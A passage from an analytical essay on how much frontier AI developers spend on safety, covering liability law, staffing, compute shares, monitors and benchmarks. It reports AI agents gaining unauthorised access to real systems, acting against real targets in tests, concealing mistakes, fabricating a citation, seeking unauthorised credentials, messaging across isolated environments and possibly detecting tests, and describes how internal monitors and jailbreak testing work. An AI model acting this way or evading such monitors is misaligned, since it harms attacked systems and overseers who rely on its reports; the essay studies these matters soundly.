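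Delay raises another difficulty because it can cost far more than a filter. Suppose holding back a model for a month would cost the developer $1 billion in profit. The negligence formula would require the delay only if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion loss by at least one percentage point. But if customers bought a rival's model that month, much of the $1 billion would go to the rival, and society would lose far less. A judge who counted all of the developer's lost profit as the burden would excuse almost any company in a close race for not delaying.

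### If the whole industry does too little

In practice, British inspectors usually compare a company with recognised good practice and seldom calculate anything. This works well in an old industry with many companies and a long record of accidents, but frontier AI has few companies and a short record. Its good practice also comes largely from the developers whose conduct is in question. If all of them spent 2% on safety, each could cite the others' spending as evidence that its own was good practice.

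Judges do not have to accept this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats had not fitted them with reliable radios, so the crews missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The EU code sets a similar standard. It defines "best practice" as the methods providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer therefore can't rely on matching its competitors.

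This answer works much better for existing safeguards than for research. The tug owners could have bought radios in a shop, but nobody can buy a reliable way to control AI systems much smarter than people. A court could hardly decide that a developer would have discovered one if it had given its researchers another 10% of the compute. If every company neglects such research, the state of the art also advances slowly, which keeps the legal standard low. A fixed minimum share has an advantage here because it supports work whose results nobody can promise.

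### After the harm

A negligence case normally begins after someone is harmed. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, compensation comes too late, and if it causes human extinction, no court will be left to award it. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a developer beforehand, but only if the company could pay the damages.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets. If the $100 billion loss occurs, the developer goes bankrupt and pays at most $20 billion. At a probability of 0.1%, its expected payment is at most $20 million, so skipping the $50 million precaution saves it money even if it is certain to lose the case. The threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worthwhile only if the developer had at least $50 billion in assets.

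A regulator can avoid both problems by acting before the harm. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to legionella bacteria from its cooling towers. Prosecutors had not shown that anybody had inhaled the bacteria, but they didn't need to, because creating the risk was the offence. The EU's fines can work in a similar way. For a developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. Even a 3% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $54 million, slightly more than the precaution would cost. The fine is tiny compared with the harm, but the company can pay it, and officials can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe if they discover what the company left out.

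### Insurance and stricter liability

Another reply is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $100 million for the 0.1% risk. If it dropped that charge once the developer took the $50 million precaution, the precaution would save the developer money. The insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the developer.

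But few insurers could promise $100 billion for a single accident, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to base a price on. In the American nuclear industry, each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, less than a sixth of the loss in the example, and the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but the public would still bear the largest losses.

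Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the table, a developer that follows the negligence formula leaves $25 million of expected harm and owes nothing for it. Under strict liability it would bear that cost too, which would give it a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered, or to limit who can use the model. Victims would not have to identify which safeguard a secretive company had failed to use. But a bankrupt developer still couldn't compensate them in full, so strict liability needs to be backed by insurance or some other source of money.

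The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to make up for catastrophes that no company could pay for. In the example, $80 billion of the possible loss is beyond the developer's means. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, that is $80 million of expected harm. If the same carelessness had a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident would restore the missing incentive. The main obstacle is the US Supreme Court, which has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. An $8 billion award for an accident that did $10 million of damage would be 800 times the harm.

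Europe has left part of this question open. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company was at fault. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), a Tech Policy Press podcast, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. A separate directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software companies strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage private property. It would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during an internal test, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market and does not cover property used only for business.

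## How much developers spend on safety, and what counts

Applying these standards starts with knowing what developers spend on safety now, but very little of that information is public. One of the few precise figures comes from Anthropic and covers a single week.

### Anthropic's sample week

Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety. This included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic called the estimate conservative because the company counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

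Anthropic chose to publish compute figures partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. Safety could therefore take up much more than 6% of Anthropic's researchers' time.

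One week is also a small sample. If a large training run was under way in mid-July, safety's share was probably lower than in a quieter week. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly. A second figure calculated the same way would be more useful than the first because it would show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace.

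Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use cost $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and chips cost the same for safety work as for everything else, the 6% used for safety cost roughly $356 million over those six months, or a little over $700 million a year.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and journalists disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D compute that went to such research. Ghaffary wrote that 6–12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That fits the first description, although monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

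The majority is probably right that the 12% measures safety. Soni and Business Today both report that Anthropic called its figures, in the plural, conservative, so the description seems to include the 12%. Counting mixed-purpose work as capability can make the 12% conservative only if it measures safety.

On that reading, AI-driven research used at most about half of the R&D compute, because 12% of half the total would already account for the whole 6%. Safety's share is twice as high in AI-driven research as overall, possibly because people still run the largest training jobs, which would add a lot of capability compute to the overall total and none to the AI-driven part.

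### What the prospectus adds

Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Reuters reviewed in September. Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said the returns on them were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive AI talent and safety.

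The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, filed on 26 October, has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

The remark about limited funds is hard to reconcile with the company's finances. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The estimated $356 million for half a year of safety compute is about 0.3% of that cash. Tripling safety compute for six months would cost roughly another $710 million, or about 0.5%. Anthropic does have plans for the money, since its compute commitments total roughly $800 billion. But over the next year, the number of chips it has running and the supply of experienced safety researchers will probably limit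 its safety work more than cash will.

In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus plays down how willing the company is to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do that, because buyers worry about anything that reduces profits. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic spends little on safety. Anthropic would have the opposite incentive in a speech to safety researchers, so such a speech would be weak evidence that it spends a lot.

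### How many people work on safety?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not tell a Bloomberg Opinion columnist how many of their staff work on safety. The columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, as Mint reported in March 2026. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

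The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are usually outsiders paid for reporting flaws. But it must have missed employees whose public profiles don't mention their safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but didn't offer better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" its number.

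Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be only about 7%. It would have had to miss nine out of ten for the true share to reach the one third that Bengio and colleagues proposed for research budgets.

The total of 11,000 is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind employs about 4,000 people, and some of them work on scientific projects such as protein folding that have little to do with frontier models. If Glass.ai had counted only employees who build or study frontier models, the share working on safety would have been higher.

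Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. The column mentions that one person wrote most of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave. The columnist sees this as a sign of how little money goes into safety, which may be fair. But it also shows that one well-placed employee can affect every model a company makes, so doubling a safety team won't necessarily double what it achieves.

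Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company had had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained after steady departures that year. This earlier figure is one former employee's count, and it covers a much narrower group than Glass.ai's, which includes people who protect users' mental health. Comparing the two is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether OpenAI's safety staff has grown.

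Anthropic has announced how many employees it is moving to safety work, but not how many do that work in total. It first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November 2026 it said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff was correct and nothing else had changed, adding 100 would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff. If the real number was 500, it would increase the staff by only a fifth.

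Moving staff from capability research to safety shifts the balance between the two more than hiring the same number of new safety staff. Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety and 900 on capability. Hiring 100 more safety staff changes the ratio from 1:9 to 1:4.5, while moving 100 people across changes it to 1:4, because capability research also loses them. Capability research may be set back more than the ratio suggests if the people who move are unusually good at building models.

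Outsiders know even less about the other large developers. Google DeepMind told the columnist that it had "an extensive team" contributing to safety across the company but gave no number, and xAI did not reply. Glass.ai did not count Meta's staff.

### What publications can show

The January 2026 count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. Gemini, a Google model, classified the titles, and the author then fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety research changed over time.

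Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Most people in AI safety would have predicted the opposite, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change its share in an average year by about 17 percentage points.

The count also left out many of Anthropic's safety posts because the company publishes them on a separate alignment site, which may explain part of the decline. The author recognises that the decline may also reflect the company now writing more about its products.

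Publications are a poor guide to how much of a company's effort goes to safety. Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, since rivals would use it, but they lose much less by publishing safety research. A company could therefore devote 5% of its research to safety but 50% of its publications. Publications can still help an outsider see what a company's safety researchers are studying.

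### Which work counts as safety?

The clearest examples of safety spending are projects that a developer would have little reason to fund if it cared only about sales, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down. People mostly disagree about whether other kinds of work count.

Mixed-purpose work is probably the largest of these. Anthropic, for example, is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned. When an environment stops rewarding a model for cheating on programming tasks, the model becomes both safer and better at programming.

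Evaluations also serve both safety and sales. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network shows how dangerous it is, but the result also helps the developer sell the model to security firms. A sensible rule would be to count a test as safety work if the result can affect whether the developer releases the model or strengthens its safeguards.

Security protects the public when it prevents criminals or hostile governments from stealing a dangerous model. It also protects trade secrets, so any company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would pay for much of it anyway. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Some of this work, but not all of it, should count as safety investment,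 because security is one of the main protections against misuse.

Misuse filters are safety measures, but they run when customers use a model, so their cost rises with sales. A company whose traffic doubles will spend about twice as much on filters without protecting anyone better. It therefore makes more sense to compare filter compute with the compute used to serve customers than with R&D compute. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, filters use as much compute as research that barely affects capability, so including them could double a developer's apparent safety effort.

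### How much the rule matters

Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute. It uses 6 for safety-only research, 10 for mixed-purpose work and 84 for capability alone. Of the 10 mixed units, 3 go to projects mainly about safety, 4 to projects that serve both aims equally and 3 to projects mainly about capability.

In the second year, total R&D compute is again 100 units. Safety-only research falls to 5 units and mixed-purpose work rises to 20, divided in the same proportions as in the first year.

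| How the developer counts mixed-purpose work | Safety share, first year | Safety share, second year |
|---|---|---|
| All as capability | 6% | 5% |
| By main purpose, with ties as capability | 9% | 11% |
| Half as safety | 11% | 15% |
| All as safety | 16% | 25% |

The choice of rule changes the first year's figure from 6% to 16% and determines whether safety's share rose or fell. A developer that used the strictest rule in the first year and the loosest in the second could report that its safety share had quadrupled.

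Dean and Larsen propose the strictest rule. Anthropic has explained how it treats projects that serve both aims equally. If it sorts the rest by their main purpose, its 6% may include some projects that Dean and Larsen would exclude. The figure is conservative compared with counting half of all mixed-purpose work, but a reasonable person might calculate a lower one.

No rule for counting safety spending is right for every purpose. A regulator trying to slow capability research should use the strictest rule, because a safety project that also makes models more capable works against that goal. Someone asking whether researchers are doing enough work on a particular danger should count mixed-purpose projects too. Counting half of each mixed-purpose project has little to recommend it beyond simplicity, since few are likely to be exactly half safety.

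A developer could avoid most of the argument by publishing the amounts separately. If it reported using 6 units for safety alone, 10 for both safety and capability, and 84 for capability alone, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred. Separate amounts for filters, security and evaluations would also help.

The total also has to include all the activities from which safety work is counted. Suppose the developer uses another 50 units to serve customers, 4 of which run misuse filters. Safety-only research and filters together then use 10 of 150 units, or 6.7%. If the developer counted the filters as safety work but left the 50 units out of the total, it could claim 10 of 100 units, or 10%.

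Dean and Larsen accept that capability research is hard to define precisely. To make classification easier to judge, they would have each developer publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. The developer would choose the projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. If a fifth of the compute in that category went to capability research, the sample would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing no capability projects. If the fraction were 5%, the chance would be about 21%, so a small amount of relabelling could easily escape notice in any one report. Readers would also have to recognise a capability project from the developer's own description.

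### Is safety part of everyone's job?

Companies that objected to Glass.ai's count argued that a list of safety staff misses most of the people who do the work. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". Google DeepMind made a similar point.

The size of a developer's safety team can be a misleading measure of its safety work. An engineer who removes instructions for making weapons from the training data may do more for safety than a researcher in a separate team whose papers nobody else in the company reads. A separate team can also give everyone else an excuse to ignore safety. A developer that trained all its engineers to notice dangerous behaviour might well be safer than one with a large safety department and careless engineers, though a count of safety staff would favour the second.

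A developer could still estimate how much of its employees' time goes to safety, just as companies that claim tax credits for research routinely estimate what share of their employees' time qualifies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 40 of whom work on safety full time, while the other 960 spend an average of 5% of their time on it. Those 960 contribute the equivalent of 48 full-time employees, which brings the safety share to 8.8%. Counting only the full-time safety staff would give 4% and miss more than half of the effort.

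The same calculation shows a limit to what the argument can explain. Safety would reach one third of all working time only if those 960 employees each spent about 31% of their time on it. That seems unlikely for people whose main job is to train better models or sell them, but a staff survey could settle it.

Anthropic's own actions also weaken the strongest form of the argument. In September it published a figure for the share of its compute used for safety, so it can evidently distinguish much of its safety work from its other work. In November it moved employees from model-building teams to safety projects, which would have achieved less if those teams had already devoted much of their effort to safety.

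If safety is part of every team's work, it should affect their decisions. Anthropic says it now assesses whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. It could report how many it has assessed, how many it changed or rejected, and how much performance it gave up as a result. A long record of rejecting algorithms that would have improved performance would be good evidence that safety is part of every team's work, even if the people responsible weren't counted as safety staff. The claim would be much harder to believe if the company had assessed 50 algorithms and accepted all of them unchanged.

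Former employees have given some evidence against the companies. According to Mint, some say they rarely saw a developer hold back a model over safety concerns. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, wrote when he left that there were constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with a company, so we can't tell from their accounts how common these problems are. But Sharma's account is harder to dismiss because he led one of the teams that an embedded approach would have to work with.

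### Costs that no budget shows

Some of what a developer gives up for safety never appears as spending. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often sacrificed "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Amodei's examples include delaying Mythos, filtering requests about biology very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

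These costs could easily exceed the safety budget. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If its safety decisions had cost it sales worth 5% of that, it would have lost $840 million in three months, more than the estimated cost of a year of safety compute at the early-2026 rate. Someone who looked only at safety spending would miss these lost sales and might rate a competitor higher for spending slightly more on safety research, even if it released every model as soon as it was ready.

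Lost sales are hard to attribute to safety because companies lose sales for many reasons. thezvi agrees that Anthropic's choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A developer might delay a model because it was short of chips, or filter biology requests mainly to avoid lawsuits. Even when safety was the reason, the company has to guess how much it would otherwise have sold, and it has a strong incentive to guess high.

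For these reasons, the safety share should not include lost revenue. A developer that wants credit for lost revenue could report it separately, using an estimate it recorded before making the decision. Outsiders could then compare that estimate with actual sales once the model went on sale.

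## Whether safety is keeping up with capability

An outsider needs measures of how safe and how capable a developer's models are to tell whether safety is improving, and whether it is improving as fast as capability. Spending figures cannot show either. Measures of capability are much better developed than measures of safety.

### How fast capability is growing

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the length of tasks that models can complete. Scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have risen roughly two to three times as fast as scores for other models.

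The public case for METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

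METR's own range for the true speed-up is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR got a higher figure by including newer internal models. As thezvi points out, a reader with only the public models could have argued that there was one jump when Mythos appeared and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change.

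METR has weaker evidence for what caused the acceleration than for the acceleration itself. It estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, but considers this number very uncertain. If the estimate is right, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR could not compare Anthropic with and without AI assistance, so it had to rely on ruling out other causes, such as faster growth in training compute, and on what the staff told it.

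Staff reports are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey for similar reasons, including the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

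A sudden rise in one company's scores could have other explanations. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have been behind on the Epoch index and caught up, or that it may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. METR's finding about compute counts against the second explanation but not the first.

Anthropic's redactions make these questions harder to settle. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions matter because, according to ETV Bharat, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that the public report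 "overall understates the level of acceleration".

No comparable investigation has measured the speed of Anthropic's safety research. AI may be accelerating this research too, since some of the company's AI-driven work is about safety. But the shares of compute that Anthropic published don't show how much the researchers learned.

### How long it takes to break a safeguard

One of the best measures of protection against misuse is how long skilled attackers need to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. The experts needed more than seven hours to find one in a model released six months later. The institute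 still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

This measure has two advantages. The attackers adapt to the defences, as real criminals would. Lengths of time can also be compared as multiples, unlike index scores. Seven hours, for example, is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes.

But two models are too few to show a trend, and the time also depends on the attackers. A more experienced team might have broken the second model in two hours. Attackers also get better tools, including AI, so a safeguard that held for seven hours last year may hold for only one hour now. To see whether protection is improving, testers should use the same methods on old and new models at the same time. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break might discourage an amateur, but it would hardly deter a government.

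The test also covers only one kind of danger. A model with an excellent biology filter could still attack computers without being told to.

### How often models do what nobody authorised

Developers also test how often a model does something its users did not authorise, and report the results in system cards. Outside testers run such tests too. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In 10 runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

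These results are direct evidence of how the models behave, but they do not show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison would require the number of runs for each model, and one run can contain several actions. Because the institute had removed the safeguards, the 8% is closer to a measure of inherent risk than of residual risk. Estimating the risk to the public would require a second rate, measured with the safeguards in place.

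A low rate of bad behaviour in tests may also mean that the model detected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Test detection makes it especially hard to compare generations of models. If a new model behaves badly in half as many tests as its predecessor but detects twice as many, its behaviour outside tests may not have improved.

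### How many actions the monitors stop

Anthropic publishes a different kind of measure, based on its AI agents' work inside the company. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000.

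A second monitor reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags one to two cases in every thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which another automated system reviews. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person, or one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

The 100% coverage is the most informative of these figures because it means that agents, at least on that platform, can't avoid the monitor by acting where it isn't running. The share of blocked actions is much harder to interpret. If it fell to one in 94,000 next year, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more of the actions it should block.

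The company can estimate how many harmful actions the monitor misses by planting some and counting how many it catches. Suppose it catches 900 of 1,000. If the 21,000 blocked decisions were all harmful and the same catch rate applied to them, the monitor would have missed about 2,300 harmful decisions. If it caught only 500 of 1,000, it would have missed 21,000. The public figure of one in 47,000 would be the same in both cases. This test is limited because staff can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of.

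Human review needs a similar check. Reviewing 50 cases a week may be enough if the automated review selects them well. Staff could test this by reading a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts that no person has reviewed and counting the serious cases.

### Reports of incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the previous six months and said it would publish such reports regularly. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that OpenAI's models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, looked for credentials they were not authorised to have, and communicated between environments meant to be isolated.

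Incident reports are the best source on failures that nobody thought to test for, which might include agents sending messages out of an isolated environment. The number of incidents is much less useful because it rises when agents do more work, monitors get better at noticing problems, or a company becomes more open. If agents did ten times as much work and incidents rose from 6 to 12, incidents per task would have fallen by 80%, but the public would still have faced twice as many incidents.

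No one can compare OpenAI's six incidents with the 21,000 decisions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in a month, because most of the blocked decisions may have been trivial and OpenAI chose which events to disclose. The industry has no common standard for such reports, so a company that publishes more incidents than its rivals may simply be looking harder for them.

### Why many safety benchmarks cannot serve

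A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed for the models of the time, so a rising score may not mean that models are getting safer.

They started with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every model's results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

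A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
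| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

A developer could raise its scores on the first four benchmarks by training a bigger model, without any extra safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They found similar correlations between benchmark scores and training compute, including 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

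The results for ethics depended heavily on the test used. More capable models scored higher on the ETHICS benchmark, which tests knowledge of what people consider right, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Someone who tracked only ETHICS would have reported steady progress and missed the increase in flattery.

Even two measures of the same property can give different results. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Calibration error, which measures this directly, had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The Brier score, another common measure, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so it also improves when a model knows more. For example, a model that is always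 50% sure and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.09, where lower is better.

Developers have used unsuitable safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. That part has questions with clear answers, and the test's creators included it to check whether models understood the questions at all. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

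A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer wrong answers about medicines, patients are safer, even if nobody at the company was working on safety. The correlation matters when someone uses the score to judge what safety work achieved or whether safety is improving faster than capability. A low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good, because scores on a badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability.

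The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because some of the models had fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) and frontier models have since become far stronger. A benchmark that separated weak models from strong ones in 2024 may give every current model nearly the same score. But the same problem affects newer results, such as the misalignment scores that Kaplan published, which were better for models with more pretraining. This may be because models have learned to recognise tests, a possibility he mentioned, or because Anthropic put more safety work into its larger models. Anyone using such scores should first repeat the analysis of Ren and colleagues on current models.

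### What extra safety work has bought

Misuse filters are some of the clearest evidence that safety research can work. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of a large collection of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, but a new version that Anthropic described a year later added only about 1%.

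In the first result, Anthropic tried the attacks on the same model with and without the filters and changed nothing else, so the filters must have made the difference. The result does not show that they would stop an equal share of real attacks. The second result shows how research can reduce the compute that protection needs. On a service that used 1,000 units of compute, the old filters would have added 237 units and the new ones about 10. Safety compute would fall sharply even if the new filters protected customers just as well.

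Filters may not be typical of safety research as a whole. They address a well-defined problem, and a developer can test a new version within days. Nobody can run a similar test of whether a research programme will make it possible to control much more capable models in three years. Economic models that include a figure for the productivity of all safety research therefore have to assume that figure.

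More capable models also help with defence. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month through Project Glasswing. Repairing these flaws could prevent many attacks. But the number found is hard to use as a measure of safety, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or how many new ones attackers have found with similar models.

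The breaches of 2026 are evidence that existing safety programmes left serious gaps. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for a test, and a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment gave them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident with Mythos 5.

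These incidents show that the models would attack real systems when nothing stopped them, and that at least one test environment was not secure. They are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, because the testers had removed them. Nor do they show that the safety programmes achieved nothing, since there might have been many more breaches without those programmes. Similarly, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor conversations without its biological weapons filters. Even a filter that performs well in tests gives no protection when it is switched off, so a developer should report how much of its traffic its filters cover as well as how often they fail.

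Anthropic concluded in its own assessment that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", as quoted by Gizmodo. Mythos had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it, and the company was using more agents than its older monitoring methods could handle. This is one developer's judgement about security at one time, but it is a clear admission that a safety programme had fallen behind. It is more credible than a claim of success because the company had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

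Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It also moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If Anthropic has fewer incidents next year, this response may be the reason. But its models, test environments and agents will also have changed, so comparing the two years could not separate the causes.

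A developer could learn more by introducing a new safeguard gradually. For example, it could give a new monitor to a randomly chosen half of its 30,000 agents for a month. Reviewers who don't know which agents were monitored could then look for serious misbehaviour in both halves. If they found 20 serious cases in the monitored half and 60 in the other, the monitor very probably caused the difference, as long as the agents in one half could not affect those in the other. This would not work for a safeguard that seems urgent, because half of the agents would have to wait for it.

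### Why a single ratio misleads

A simple test would be to divide progress on safety by progress on capability and see whether the result is above one. The idea draws on earlier work by Hendrycks and Mazeika, cited by Ren and colleagues, which called for research that makes AI systems safer than the usual growth in capability would make them. One way to apply this to a research method is to divide the gain in safety it produces by the gain in capability, which gives a safety-capabilities ratio.

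Suppose method A raises a safety score by 10 points and a capability score by 1, while method B raises both by 12. The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 10 for A and 1 for B, so A looks better for someone who wants safety to catch up. The comparison works even though the two scores have different units. If the capability test had ten times as many points, the ratios would be 1 and 0.1, and A's would still be ten times B's.

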